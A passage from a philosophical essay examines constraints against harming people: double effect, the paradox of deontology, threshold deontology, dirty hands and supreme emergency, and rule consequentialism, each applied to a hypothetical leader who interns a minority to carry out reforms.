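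The fourth condition stops the doctrine from excusing every unintended harm. Foot recalled merchants who sold cooking oil they knew was poisonous. They did not aim to kill anyone, but they were still murderers, because making a living is not a good enough reason to kill people. Many writers, including Walzer, also expect the agent to look for less harmful alternatives.

Traditional Catholic writers treat the ban on intended killing as absolute. A secular version only requires a stronger justification for harming people as a means than for causing the same harm as a side effect. In the reformer case, the majority gains 4.95 units for every unit the minority loses, if success is certain. Someone who requires the benefit to be at least twice the harm when the harm is a side effect, and ten times when it is a means, would therefore accept the leader's plan only if the harm is a side effect.

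Foot eventually rejected double effect as the main explanation of her cases. She imagined a hospital that can save five patients by making a gas, but the process releases lethal fumes into the room of another patient who cannot be moved. His death would not help save the five, so it is only a side effect, yet making the gas seems wrong. Foot concluded that the difference between injuring people and failing to help them matters far more than the difference between intending harm and foreseeing it. But her bystander problem remains, and neither distinction alone fits every verdict.

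### Obstacles and tools

Double effect also depends on identifying what an agent intends, which is hard. Foot described a party of cave explorers who are trapped by rising water behind a fat man stuck in the exit, and who have a stick of dynamite. It would be ridiculous, she thought, for them to claim that they intended only to blow him out of the cave and merely foresaw his death. The problem of closeness, as philosophers call it, is to say how close a harm must be to what an agent intends before it counts as intended too.

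Jonathan Bennett gave a more troubling example, which Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993) discuss at length in *Quinn on Double Effect*. A terror bomber who wants to frighten the enemy needs the civilians only to seem dead until the war is over. The plan would work just as well if they miraculously came back to life afterwards. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, notes that the doctrine permits almost anything if people intend only what their plans strictly require. The reformer could likewise claim to need the prisoners only out of the way, and to be content for them to be happy in the camps, so that their misery is a side effect.

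Warren Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, restated the doctrine to block this excuse. He called harm direct when it results at least partly from the agent deliberately involving the victims in something to further a purpose through their involvement. The agent need not want the harm. The terror bomber deliberately bombs the civilians to frighten others, and the bombing kills the civilians. The reformer deliberately confines people in order to take power, and each of them loses 20 units as a result of the confinement. Quinn thought direct harm was harder to justify because the agent presumes the victims are available for the agent's purposes.

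Quinn also divided direct harm into eliminative agency, in which the agent removes someone who is an obstacle, and opportunistic agency, in which the agent exploits someone whose presence is useful. *On Killing Threats as a Means* (2015) describes how Jonathan Quong applied this distinction to people who endanger others through no fault of their own. According to Quong, killing such a person to save one's own life only eliminates a threat, whereas killing a bystander for the same purpose uses the bystander as a tool for survival. The paper accepts that the distinction is plausible at first sight but argues that it is not enough to explain why one may kill innocent threats.

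Eliminative harm may still not be justified, as Foot's story of the fat man shows. In one version, his head is outside the cave and rescuers will eventually free him. The explorers gain nothing from his presence, so blowing him up would be purely eliminative, but it would still kill an innocent man who would otherwise have lived. Foot thought it may matter whether a person's presence is itself the threat to the others. That gives the explorers a stronger case than the surgeon has, but it may still not be a good one.

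### Three versions of the reformer case

Suppose that the reforms are certain to succeed in each of three countries, and that 100,000 people in each country lose 20 units each. The total is 7.9 million units in every country, so premise 1 gives no reason to judge the three cases differently.

In the first country, the leader interns the minority because its members would resist the seizure of power. The leader would do just as well, or better, if they had never lived there, so the leader does not use them as a means. Someone who relied on the Means Principle alone would therefore have to decide by the total good, which favours internment. This is a serious gap, since people who seize power often just want their opponents out of the way. Quinn's account closes the gap, because the internment is direct harm even though it is eliminative. People who would resist an unlawful seizure of power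 are blocking a plan, and they do not lose their rights by doing so, even if the leader compares them with an attacker or with the fat man whose body traps the explorers.

In the second country, the leader falsely blames the minority for the country's poverty and interns its members to unite everyone else. This is what McCloskey's sheriff does, but on a national scale. The plan depends on having a minority to blame, and if the majority stopped hating it, the leader would have to stir up the hatred again. The harm is opportunistic and fails every test described so far.

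In the third country, the leader exports grain to pay for machinery, and the people of one remote district go hungry. The leader would be glad if they found other food, so their hunger is a side-effect harm, and the policy satisfies the second and third conditions of double effect. But the leader still has to show that the reason is serious enough and that slower exports or emergency relief would not have been better. If officials take the district's own harvest, they injure its people in much the same way as the hospital injures the patient in Foot's gas case, and it is no defence that the hunger serves no purpose. If the leader withholds relief because hungry people are easier to control, the hunger becomes a means.

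People may also disagree about whether a harm is a means or a side effect. Research by Joshua Knobe suggests that people are more likely to say that someone caused a result intentionally if they disapprove of the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an agent who diverts a trolley onto a workman to spare a rare wildflower. Some people would say that this agent intends the workman's death, but that a bystander who diverts the trolley to save five people merely foresees it. A leader's supporters and the victims of a famine could therefore sincerely disagree about whether the famine was an unfortunate side effect or a weapon. Asking what the leader would do if the harm failed to happen is more reliable than accepting either side's description.

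### Whether intention matters

Fischer and his co-authors argue that Quinn has not solved the problem of closeness. In their example, Jack wants to ask Mary for a date in the library but would feel awkward with Sam sitting nearby. He sends Sam to a coffeehouse by lying about music there, and a drunk driver kills Sam on the way. Jack has wronged Sam slightly by lying, and he has deliberately involved Sam in something that serves his own purpose and results in Sam's death. By Quinn's definition this is direct harm, though nobody would class Jack with a terror bomber. Quinn could require the harm to come from the very feature that serves the agent's purpose. Jack's act would then not count as direct harm, because he needed Sam out of the library, not on the road. But the terror bomber's act would not count either, because the bomber needed his victims only to appear dead.

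This objection matters less for a prison camp, where the confinement that serves the leader also does much of the harm. It matters more if a leader moves a minority to a distant province to break up its vote, and thousands die of disease there. Whether those deaths count as direct harm depends on how one reads Quinn.

T. M. Scanlon doubts that intentions affect permissibility at all. On his view, a bad intention shows what is wrong with how a person decided, but it cannot make an otherwise permissible act impermissible. Suppose a bystander turns the trolley away from the five only because he hates the man on the side-track. He is a terrible person, but it would be strange to tell him to leave the five to die because his motives are bad. Reibetanz (1998) makes a related objection to Quinn, arguing that people can do permissible things for the very reasons Quinn finds offensive, so his explanation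 would rule out acts that the doctrine is supposed to allow.

FitzPatrick (2003), in *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility*, defends the doctrine by arguing that this kind of objection misunderstands the role of intention. He distinguishes types of intention from the particular intentions people happen to have. On this view, one can ask whether an act would be justified as part of a plan to save five people, whatever the person at the switch actually intends.

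The reply seems right for politics, where nobody can inspect a leader's mind. Scanlon's point does mean that a good motive cannot make the second version of the reformer case permissible, and that a bad motive does not by itself make the third wrong. But the Means Principle relies on a difference that can be seen in the plans themselves, without knowing anyone's state of mind. Blaming a minority requires a minority to blame, while exporting grain does not require anyone to starve.

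### Accepting the unwelcome verdicts

Some consequentialists admit that their theory would allow the framing or the transplant, but still hold it. J. J. C. Smart conceded in 1973 that a utilitarian would have to frame the innocent man if that were the only way to prevent something worse. He disliked the conclusion and hoped such situations would hardly ever arise, but he thought a general theory could count for more than a reaction to one strange case. Shelly Kagan argued in *The Limits of Morality* (1989) that the burden of proof falls on defenders of constraints, who have not justified the distinctions they rely on, such as the one between doing harm and allowing it.

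Consequentialists can add that real surgeons and sheriffs should never act this way, since they would usually be wrong about the facts and would destroy trust in hospitals and courts. These reasons count against most real plans, but they do not make the imaginary surgeon's act wrong in itself.

A recent argument challenges constraints on harming people without assuming that the total good is what matters. *The best argument against deontology is about suitcases*, a post about Kacper Kowalczyk's paper *People in Suitcases*, describes three people, A, B and C, each inside a suitcase. One suitcase is on a footbridge and two are on the track below, but nobody knows who is in which. Pushing the suitcase off the bridge will kill the person inside but stop a train from killing the other two. Each person has a two-in-three chance of dying if nobody pushes and a one-in-three chance if somebody does,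 so all three would want the push.

A deontologist who forbids the push while the suitcase on the bridge is closed has to refuse something that would improve everyone's prospects. One who allows it faces the difficulty that Rüger raised with the hostages in opaque boxes, because the constraint would forbid the push as soon as anybody opened the suitcase. The reformer's lottery has the same problem once the guards come for the people whose names were drawn. Deontologists can answer that better prospects are not the same as consent, and that the guards would still be using people who object. But they then have to accept that respecting a right can be worse, judged in advance, for everyone it protects.

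### One violation to prevent five

If violating rights is so bad, it seems odd to forbid a violation that would prevent several others. Robert Nozick raised this puzzle in 1974, when he contrasted constraints with a "utilitarianism of rights", on which people should minimize the total number of violations. Samuel Scheffler developed it into what philosophers now call the paradox of deontology. *Paradox of Deontology* (Hurley 2013) gives the example of a person who could violate one victim's rights to stop two other people from violating the rights of two other victims. Most people think that she must not do it.

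One reply is that duties are personal. Each of us has a duty not to kill, which is different from a duty to reduce the number of killings, just as a parent's duty to feed a child is not a duty to maximise the number of children whom parents feed. Critics find this self-absorbed, since it seems to let people avoid doing wrong themselves while the world gets much worse. *Intuition, System, and the “paradox” of deontology* offers another reply, which its author also finds in Kant. Some reasons come from the past or the present rather than the future. For example, someone who has made a promise has a reason to keep it that doesn't depend on how many promises will be kept elsewhere.

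One could also deny that wrongs done to different people add up, much as Taurek denied that losses do. But if neither wrongs nor deaths add up, nobody has a reason to turn the trolley away from the five.

Frances Kamm argues that constraints protect people's inviolability. People are inviolable to the extent that others may not harm them for the sake of a greater good. If it were permissible to kill one person to prevent five killings, everyone would be less inviolable, including the five. If it is not permissible, the five die and their killers wrong them, but everyone keeps the status of a person whom others may not treat in this way. Kamm therefore distinguishes being violated from being violable. In the reformer's country, a rule that permits internment would change the majority's status too, because the state would be permitted to intern any of them whenever doing so would serve a greater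 good.

Kagan answered that people could also have a kind of status that depends on how much others must do to save them. If it is permissible to kill one person to save five, everyone has more of this status, and Kamm needs to explain why it matters less than inviolability. Critics have also objected that even if it might be good to be highly inviolable, it doesn't follow that we are. Kamm's reply makes clear what people would lose if there were no constraints, but it is less likely to persuade someone who thinks the five would lose more by dying.

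Chappell has since argued that constraints conflict with taking killing seriously. Chappell's *The Cost of Constraints* (2021) sets out the argument step by step, and *Preference and Prevention* (2022), a Nanyang Technological University notice of a talk, summarises it. The argument compares four outcomes of a case in which five murderers are each about to kill someone, and the protagonist may be able to stop them by killing an innocent stranger.

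| Outcome | What the protagonist does | Victims |
|---|---|---|
| Five Killings | Nothing | 5 |
| One Killing to Prevent Five | Kills the stranger to stop the others, and succeeds | 1 |
| Failed Prevention | Kills the stranger to stop the others, and fails | 6 |
| Six Killings | Murders the stranger for fun | 6 |

Chappell assumes that bystanders should generally hope that people do not act wrongly. A deontologist should then prefer Five Killings to One Killing to Prevent Five. Suppose that Six Killings has a value of 0 and that one fewer ordinary murder is worth 1. Five Killings then has a value of 1, so One Killing to Prevent Five must be below 1. Failed Prevention cannot be below 0, because killing someone in the hope of saving others is no worse than killing them for fun. The difference in value between successful and failed prevention is therefore less than 1. But failure means that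 five more people die, which surely matters more than a single ordinary murder.

Kieran Setiya, whom Chappell quotes, defended the deontologist's preference by saying that once only a wrongful killing can save the five, "the damage has been done", and killing the stranger just makes matters worse. Chappell replies that if most of the damage is already done, actually saving the five would gain little, which is hard to believe.

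A deontologist's best reply is probably to reject the assumption about bystanders. One of Chappell's readers said that he would prefer the outcome with one victim and still consider the killing wrong. Chappell thinks that this concedes most of the point, since a constraint matters little if everyone should want people to break it. But if duties are personal, a bystander's hopes need not match the agent's duties. Someone might also hope that the protagonist refrains but, once the stranger is dead, hope very strongly that the attempt succeeds. Chappell's argument compares both hopes on a single scale, and a deontologist can question whether they are comparable. Either reply has the drawback of loosening the connection between what people should do and what others should want them to do.

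Foot noticed a practical danger in giving up constraints altogether. If we had to torture one person whenever a tyrant would otherwise torture five, anyone could oblige us to do something terrible by threatening something worse. She thought the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to stop others from injuring them, though she left open what people may do when a great many lives are at stake.

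The paradox doesn't help the reformer in the worked example, whose plan makes people better off but doesn't prevent any other internments. Even a follower of the "utilitarianism of rights" would have to condemn the plan, because it increases the number of violations by 100,000. The paradox does help a leader who can show that a rival would otherwise intern half a million people. That leader would need good evidence of what the rival would do, and has an obvious motive to exaggerate the threat.

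## Emergencies, thresholds and guilt in politics

Foot left open what people may do when a great many lives are at stake. Absolutists think that some acts, such as murder and torture, are wrong whatever the consequences of refusing, and Kant endorsed the saying that justice should be done though the world perish. Most people find this too strict if one death could save a city. Yet if leaders may break a constraint whenever doing so would raise the total good, it does not constrain them. Several philosophers have looked for a position in between, and some think that a leader who rightly breaks a constraint is still guilty of a wrong.

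### Where constraints give way

Threshold deontology is the view that moral constraints hold until the consequences of respecting them become very bad. The legal philosopher Michael Moore adopted it in a 1989 article on torture, which Alexander (2000) discusses in *Deontology at the Threshold*. Moore compares a constraint to a dam, which holds back rising water until the water is high enough to spill over the top.

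*Three Worries about Moderate Deontology* (Cook, 2017) quotes Thomas Nagel's suggestion that killing an innocent person is wrong unless it is the only way to prevent some very large evil, such as the deaths of fifty innocent people. With fifty deaths as the threshold, the main positions compare as follows.

| Lives saved by killing one person | Act consequentialist | Threshold deontologist | Absolutist |
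|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Kill | Do not kill | Do not kill |
| 49 | Kill | Do not kill | Do not kill |
| 50 | Kill | May kill | Do not kill |
| 1,000,000 | Kill | May kill | Do not kill |

The threshold may be the same for every constraint or, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, it may rise with the gravity of the wrong. On a sliding scale, saving one life might justify a lie, but it would take saving fifty to justify a killing.

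Leaders rarely know that breaking a constraint will work. If killing one person has a one-in-ten chance of saving the others, a threshold of fifty expected lives requires 500 people to be in danger. But a one-in-a-million chance of saving 50 million people also has an expected value of fifty lives, so a leader with very weak evidence could meet the threshold by describing a bigger catastrophe. Nagel rules this out in *War and Massacre* by keeping absolute restrictions unless the reasons for breaking them are "overpoweringly weighty and extremely certain", and he thinks that even then the dilemma may have no solution.

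### Objections to thresholds

The most common complaint about thresholds is that any particular number is arbitrary. Ellis, in *Deontology and the Arbitrary*, imagines terrorists who will kill their hostages unless someone else commits a murder. Most people who reject absolutism would refuse to murder one person to save one hostage, but would allow it to save 400. Somewhere between one and 400, the murder must become permissible. Ellis asks what could explain why this happens at 27, say, and not at 26.

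He argues that appealing to a wise person's good judgement doesn't solve the problem, because judgement needs considerations to weigh. A driver who speeds to get a heart patient to hospital can compare the danger of speeding with the danger of delay, because speed limits exist to protect life. Deontologists can't make the same kind of comparison about murder, because they hold that its wrongness doesn't come from its consequences.

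Cook replies that people's considered moral intuitions can set the threshold, and that people can revise it as they learn more and argue with one another. Alexander has said that even if almost everyone's intuition favoured a threshold of 56, he would want a deeper explanation. Cook thinks this is too much to ask of a theory meant only to systematise common sense. But such a theory is of little use to someone who doubts that common sense is right.

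It may be better to admit that the boundary is vague. Nobody can say exactly how many grains of sand make a heap, but three are too few and a million are enough. Likewise, saving two people may clearly be too little to justify a murder, and saving a million clearly enough, even if no fact settles whether saving 27 is enough. Threshold deontologists can therefore be confident about extreme cases without naming a number, much as prioritarians can favour the worse off without knowing exactly how much extra weight to give them. This still does not explain how to weigh a wrong against a disaster. The vagueness is a more serious problem in politics, where the person who decides whether a disaster is large enough may benefit from the answer.

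Alexander also objects that thresholds produce odd results in cases near the threshold. Cook quotes three examples in which police may torture one innocent person only if at least 100 lives are at stake.

- A terrorist has hidden 100 hostages in different places, each with a bomb. The police torture his innocent mother until he reveals where one hostage is. Only 99 are now in danger, so the police must stop, and they have tortured someone to save a single life.
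- Only 99 hostages are in danger. The police lure a man in a wheelchair close to the bomb, which makes 100, and then torture the mother and save everybody. The man may even be better off, because the blast might have injured him where he was before.
- The police save 100 hostages by torturing the terrorist's innocent brother and sister. They were allowed to torture one person but not two, and it is unclear whose rights they violated.

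Cook answers the first example by judging the torture as a whole. The rescue of all 100 hostages justifies it, so the police may continue until everyone is safe. If the terrorist reveals only fifty locations, the torture was never permissible. This removes the odd result but leaves another, because a second group of officers who arrived when 99 hostages remained could not begin torturing the mother, though their colleagues could continue.

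In the second example, Cook thinks the police wrong the man in the wheelchair because they use him to make the torture permissible. Saving a million lives might justify both wrongs, but a danger that barely justifies the torture cannot justify the luring too. In the third example, one could say that both siblings have a complaint, since nothing marks out either as the one the police were allowed to torture.

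These replies are reasonable, but something like the wheelchair example could realistically happen in politics. A ruler who needs a large danger to justify emergency measures can delay an evacuation, provoke a neighbouring country or let a riot spread. Threshold deontologists should therefore not count any danger that the ruler created or chose to leave in place.

Alexander worries more generally that threshold deontologists treat victims as expendable resources once a threshold is reached. Johnson (2019), in *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)*, answers with two cases. Claudia, a rich entrepreneur, saves 10,000 people by giving a million dollars to charity. Janik saves 10,001 people from a bomb, but only by killing an innocent bystander in whose body someone has put the detonator. Both save 10,000 on balance. We would admire Claudia for acting with pride and enthusiasm,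 but if Janik did the same, we would worry about his character. Johnson thinks Janik should feel "tragic remorse", a term she takes from the philosopher Stephen de Wijze. In her view, the constraint against killing still applies to him, and he owes something to the person he killed, although he did not act wrongly.

### Dirty hands from Machiavelli to Walzer

De Wijze disagrees with Johnson on the last point, and thinks people like Janik do wrong in order to do right. A leader has dirty hands when he does what is politically right but commits a moral wrong in doing it. The idea goes back at least to Niccolò Machiavelli, who wrote in *The Prince* (1513) that a ruler must learn "how not to be good". His examples of founders and reformers include Romulus, who murdered his brother, and Numa, who lied to the people.

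Walzer (1973) argues in *Political Action* that Machiavelli judged whether a ruler used cruelty well by its results, but never doubted that cruelty was bad. This is more disturbing than the view readers often attribute to Machiavelli, that success justifies cruelty. If good results made cruelty right, a ruler would only need to learn a more complicated way of being good. Machiavelli offered successful rulers power and glory, and said nothing about how they should feel about their crimes.

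The sociologist Max Weber was more interested in what politics does to the people who practise it. In *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), he contrasted an ethic of ultimate ends, whose followers do what is right and leave the results to God, with an ethic of responsibility, whose followers must answer for the foreseeable results of their actions. Politicians need the second, he argued, because they use force, and if they refuse to use it against evil, they share responsibility for what follows. But Weber did not think responsible politicians could clear their consciences just by calculating results. *Political Violence* (Finlay, 2023) quotes his view that no ethic can say when, or how far, a good end justifies dangerous means.

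Walzer took the phrase "dirty hands" from a play by Jean-Paul Sartre, in which a Communist leader asks whether anyone can govern innocently. Walzer thinks no one can. Politicians claim to act for everyone but also serve themselves, since success brings them power and glory. They also rule over other people and use or threaten violence. He gives two examples, one about winning power and one about using it.

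In the first, a decent candidate can win an important election only by making a deal with a dishonest ward boss, who controls votes in part of the city and wants contracts for building schools over the next four years. The candidate hesitates, perhaps because he thinks the deal is dishonest or fears that such deals will later keep him from achieving what he is running for. He may also wonder whether he is tempted by the good of the campaign or by his own career. Walzer thinks that the candidate's supporters should hope he makes the deal, and that they want him to be the one who makes it because he has scruples about it.

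In the second example, a politician wins office by promising to end a long colonial war. He goes to the colonial capital to negotiate and learns that rebels have hidden bombs in apartment buildings, set to explode within 24 hours. The authorities hold a rebel leader who knows, or probably knows, where the bombs are. The politician orders the man tortured, though he believes torture is always wrong and said so angrily in his campaign. In Walzer's view, he has committed a moral crime, and his willingness to admit his guilt is the only evidence he can offer that he is still a good man.

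The two cases offer very different support to a leader who wants to harm a minority. The torture order responds to an immediate threat to many lives. The candidate gives the ward boss contracts in exchange for votes, and a principle broad enough to excuse that might also excuse much ordinary corruption. Neither leader's guilt makes his act necessary. If the bombs could have been found another way, the torture was wrong however much the politician suffered over it.

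### Whether an act can be both right and wrong

The philosopher Kai Nielsen called the problem of dirty hands "a conceptual confusion with unfortunate moral residues". He thinks that leaders who face two evils should choose the lesser. They will probably feel guilty afterwards, but that feeling does not make them guilty. Absolutists avoid the paradox in the opposite way. They hold that torture is always wrong, so the politician should not order it and does no wrong by refusing.

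Walzer considers a utilitarian reply that good people should feel guilty when they break important rules, because people who feel that way will not break them too readily. He objects that a politician who came to believe that he was innocent, and that his guilt was merely useful, would tend to stop feeling guilty.

He illustrates the difference with firing squads in which some rifles contain blanks, so that nobody knows who fired a fatal shot. If the execution is just, the blanks spare the soldiers, who are innocent, some pain. But suppose a soldier believes the prisoner is innocent and takes part for some overriding reason. If the blanks comfort him, he cannot have taken that belief very seriously.

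Another way out of the paradox is to claim that necessity sometimes overrides morality altogether. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with this view using the diary of Hanna Levy-Haas, who survived the Belsen concentration camp. A fellow prisoner, a professor, argued that the need to survive had replaced morality there. She rejected this as an excuse for betraying one's principles to save oneself. If a prisoner in Belsen could still recognise moral demands, a ruler with an army can hardly claim to be exempt from them.

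Much of the disagreement disappears if one separates what the politician should do from what he owes the victim. Someone can hold that the politician should order the torture, all things considered, and also that the order infringes the prisoner's right not to be tortured. The politician would then owe the prisoner an apology and compensation. Nielsen could accept these obligations without accepting that the politician did wrong, and Johnson's position is close to this. Walzer would say that this view leaves out the guilt. But it keeps the part of his view that matters most for the victims, that a good result does not cancel their complaint, without calling the same decision both right and wrong.

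Absolutists answer the torture case differently, by denying that anything like it happens. The philosopher Henry Shue opposed torture in the 1970s but allowed that an extreme case might justify it. In 2006 he described such cases as a "dreamland", because ticking-bomb stories depend on knowledge that real interrogators do not have. His change of mind is about practice and does not settle what would be right if the police did know about the bomb, the prisoner and the lack of alternatives, but that question rarely arises for anyone in office.

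### Whether to punish such leaders

Walzer thinks leaders with dirty hands should face a penalty. Weber's politician suffers for his decisions, but he also decides how much to suffer, and Walzer suspects that some such leaders are hypocrites. He prefers the approach of Albert Camus, whose play *The Just Assassins* is about Russian terrorists who kill for their cause and accept execution as their punishment. Ideally, Walzer argues, we would honour leaders for the good they did and punish them for the wrong. He admits there is usually nobody to punish them.

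Critics such as Neil Levy and Tamar Meisels find it hard to justify punishing people for doing what they had to do. If citizens wanted the leader to act, it also seems hypocritical for them to enjoy the benefits and punish only the leader. De Wijze argues that citizens share the burden and should help compensate the victims, for example through higher taxes, even if they opposed the decision. Compensation is easier to defend than punishment because people can owe repairs for damage they had good reason to cause, so no one has to settle how much blame the leader deserves.

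A trial or public inquiry could be worthwhile even if the leader turned out to deserve no punishment. It would test whether the danger was real and whether the leader had alternatives. Leaders who expected one would also have a reason to be careful. But a promise by the reformer in the worked example to accept a future penalty would mean little, because nobody would be left with the power to impose it.

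### Supreme emergency

Walzer later made the conditions for dirty hands much stricter. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he argued that a political community may deliberately kill innocent people in a supreme emergency, when it faces an imminent disaster of the most terrible kind. His main example was the British bombing of German cities early in the Second World War. Britain's declared policy before the war was not to attack cities in this way, and its air force followed that policy at first. Walzer thought the bombing was gravely immoral, but that Britain had to do it because a Nazi victory was so likely and would have been so terrible. He didn't say exactly when the emergency ended, but his argument seems to cover the period up to about the end of 1941. He condemned the later bombing of Germany, and the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, as simply immoral.

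In a later essay, "Emergency Ethics", Walzer wrote that dirty hands are permissible only when the "ongoingness" of the community is at stake. The deal with the ward boss clearly fails this test, and so does torturing a prisoner to save people in a few apartment buildings.

Walzer is unclear about what a community has to be about to lose, writing sometimes about the massacre or enslavement of a people and sometimes about the end of its way of life. Foreign rulers may suppress a nation's religion and political freedoms, but many occupied peoples have survived, and some have rebuilt much of what they lost. Killing thousands of children in another country to avoid occupation is far harder to justify than killing them to prevent a genocide. Finlay suggests that Walzer may have had a third kind of loss in mind, the destruction of the morality that actual communities live by. Nazi rule threatened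 that, but Walzer also recognised that a country which defends itself by massacre puts its own morality at risk.

Walzer did not extend this permission to individuals. He thought that a person under attack may not kill an innocent bystander to survive, and admitted that he could not fully explain why a community may do the equivalent. He was also reluctant to extend the permission to groups without a state. He once imagined Jewish militants attacking German civilians in the 1940s, and said the attacks might have been excusable if they had been likely to stop the mass murder of the Jews, though he thought that very unlikely. The killing must therefore have a real chance of preventing the danger, even when the danger is terrible.

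The British example is open to question on this point. In *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war*, Bellamy argues that Walzer's case is historically doubtful and strategically flawed. He holds that sound strategy directs force against the enemy's military, so military necessity can never require attacks on civilians. That may be too strong, since a country might have no other way of striking back. But Walzer's argument works only if city bombing was likely to help and was better than every other use of the bombers, and the danger of a Nazi victory does not establish either.

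Primoratz, in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, finds Walzer's account too vague and proposes a narrower exception for a "moral disaster", under which deliberately killing civilians would still be almost absolutely wrong. Walzer reserves supreme emergency for intentional killing, but Neu, in *The supreme emergency of war*, thinks leaders already face one when they have moral reasons to do something they foresee will kill innocent people. On this view, a leader cannot escape the problem by relying on double effect and calling the deaths a side effect.

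### Averting a catastrophe and achieving an improvement

All these exceptions are for preventing something terrible, and rule consequentialists usually allow one for preventing disaster too. The reformer, however, wants to make life better. According to Alexander, Moore thinks a large balance of good can justify an otherwise wrongful act, especially when the act averts horrors rather than making people very well off. Walzer similarly rejected the excuses of recent terrorists, arguing that they were pursuing political success rather than avoiding disaster.

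The numbers alone do not support this distinction. Suppose that the good must be at least fifty times the harm, and that success is certain. The 100,000 interned people lose 2 million units, so everyone else must gain at least 100 million, or about 10.1 units each. In the original plan they gain one unit each, which is far too little. But a more ambitious reformer could promise each of them 11 units. That makes 108.9 million units, or about 54 times the minority's loss, and it could come about in very different ways:

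- In a comfortable country, the reforms raise everyone else from 40 units to 51.
- In a country facing famine, the reforms keep everyone else at 20 units when they would otherwise fall to 9.
- In a country where people have gone hungry for generations, the reforms raise everyone else from 9 units to 20.

A threshold based only on total harm permits internment in all three. A threshold deontologist can reject internment in the comfortable country by counting only serious harms, for reasons like those that Scanlon and Voorhoeve give against letting many weak complaints outweigh a grave one.

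The hungry country is a harder case. Ending a long famine improves on what people are used to, but a starving person is just as badly off whether the famine began last month or a century ago. It would be strange if a government were allowed to do more to prevent a new famine than to end an old one. The test should be how badly people will fare without the plan, whatever they had before.

The difference in time still makes Premise 4, that no less harmful route exists, more plausible in a sudden emergency. A country with only weeks before a famine may have no chance to try other policies, whereas one that has been hungry for generations can usually try land reform, foreign aid or a peaceful campaign first. The gain is also easier to predict when a government is trying to preserve conditions people already know. Someone who promises a society that has never existed has much less evidence to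 offer. Revolutionaries often make that promise while also claiming to be ending an intolerable present.

Averting a catastrophe can justify some actions that pursuing prosperity cannot, but only when the threatened harm is severe, the evidence is good and there are no alternatives. A leader does not meet any of these conditions by calling slow growth a national emergency.

### Who declares the emergency

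Walzer's candidate was right to doubt his own motives, and a ruler who would gain emergency powers has even more reason to doubt his. When terrorists claimed to have tried everything else, Walzer was sceptical, and wrote that their "last resort" is last only "for the sake of the excuse", not after an actual series of attempts. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that he showed no such doubts about governments that made the same claim. Finlay reports a related worry that any state facing defeat can declare a supreme emergency if losing independence is enough to justify one. *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"* raises the question of whether the enemy could use the idea too. If both sides may bomb cities whenever they sincerely fear defeat, civilians lose their protection when they are most likely to need it.

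How far citizens can trust a declaration of emergency depends on the ruler's incentives, as an invented example shows. Suppose that real emergencies occur in 20 years out of 400, and that leaders always declare them. A careful leader also raises a false alarm in one out of twenty of the 380 quiet years. That adds 19 false declarations, so about half of all the declarations are correct. A leader who wants emergency powers raises a false alarm in half of the quiet years, which adds 190, so fewer than one in ten are correct. Citizens who hear only the declaration should therefore want to know what the ruler gains by it, and whether someone who gains nothing has seen the evidence.

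A separate problem is that emergency measures can outlast the emergency. On Walzer's account, the emergency that justified bombing German cities was over by about the end of 1941, but the bombing continued until 1945, and some of the most destructive raids, such as those on Hamburg and Dresden, came in the later years. Britain was a democracy with a parliament that could question ministers, and a ruler without one would find it even easier to continue.

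The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that leaders who plead necessity also have a duty to change the circumstances that created it. A leader who inherits an unjust war, for example, may have to continue it briefly to withdraw safely, but should also remove the officials and policies that led to it. If the leader makes no such effort, there is little reason to believe the plea.

The reformer's internment plan does badly on this test. If the leader interns people to stop them resisting, they will have the same reason to resist after their release, for as long as the leader governs without their consent. The danger that supposedly justifies the camps would then last as long as the leader's rule. The judges and legislators who could declare the danger over are also among the people the leader would have to remove.

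## Judging acts by the best general rules

The reformer in the worked example asks whether one seizure of power would do more good than harm, while a rule consequentialist asks what would happen if people generally accepted a rule permitting such seizures. On this view, an act is wrong if it breaks the rules whose general acceptance would have the best expected consequences, even when breaking them would do more good on this occasion. Rule consequentialists therefore reject premise 1, which judges each act by its own expected total. Unlike deontologists, they justify the rules entirely by the consequences of accepting them.

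### From Berkeley to Harsanyi

The philosopher George Berkeley was arguably the first rule consequentialist. In *Passive Obedience* (1712), he held that God wants the well-being of all people in all nations and ages. People could pursue it by doing whatever seemed best for the public on each occasion, or by following fixed rules that would promote it if everyone followed them. Berkeley objected to judging case by case because even the wisest people cannot foresee all the results of an act, and working them out would take too long. Nobody could judge anyone else's conduct either, even a perjurer's, because each person's standard would be "buried in his own Breast". He concluded that people should choose rules that serve the public good and then follow them, rather than judge each act by its results.

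Berkeley most wanted to defend the rule against rebellion, and he allowed no exception to it, even if the oppression was unbearable and the rebels were sure to succeed. He compared it to gravity, which does not stop working when a prince on whom a kingdom depends falls off a precipice. He also argued that rebels are certain to add to the public's misery for a time but never certain to reduce it later. The rule protects tyrants as well as decent governments. But a reformer who seized power would break the rule and could not appeal to it afterwards, because Berkeley denied that subjects must submit to people who take power "by Craft or Violence".

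Later rule consequentialists dropped the appeal to God's will. The American philosopher Richard Brandt at first judged rules by what would happen if people obeyed them. From the 1960s he also considered the burdens of teaching them, and the theory's defenders came to look at the effects of accepting rules as well as obeying them.

*Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982) reprinted an essay in which Harsanyi argued for rule utilitarianism. He imagined that 1,000 voters favour an important measure, 800 oppose it, and voting is slightly inconvenient. An act utilitarian who favours the measure votes only if their vote is likely to be decisive, which requires exactly 800 other supporters to turn out. Since this is very unlikely, most supporters stay at home and the measure fails. Rule utilitarians have to choose one policy for all supporters, and they all vote because everyone voting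 is better than nobody voting.

Harsanyi underestimates act utilitarians' willingness to make an effort, because even a small chance of deciding the result can be worth a short walk if enough depends on it. But people who choose a common rule can achieve things that people who decide separately may not.

### How to score a code

Brad Hooker has developed the best-known current version of rule-consequentialism. Woollard (2022) quotes his formula in *Hooker's rule-consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions*. Under this formula, an act is wrong if it breaks the code of rules that would have the greatest expected value if the overwhelming majority of people everywhere, in each new generation, internalised it. Value means well-being, with some priority for the worst off. People who have internalised a rule are disposed to follow it, to feel guilty if they break it and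 to blame others who do.

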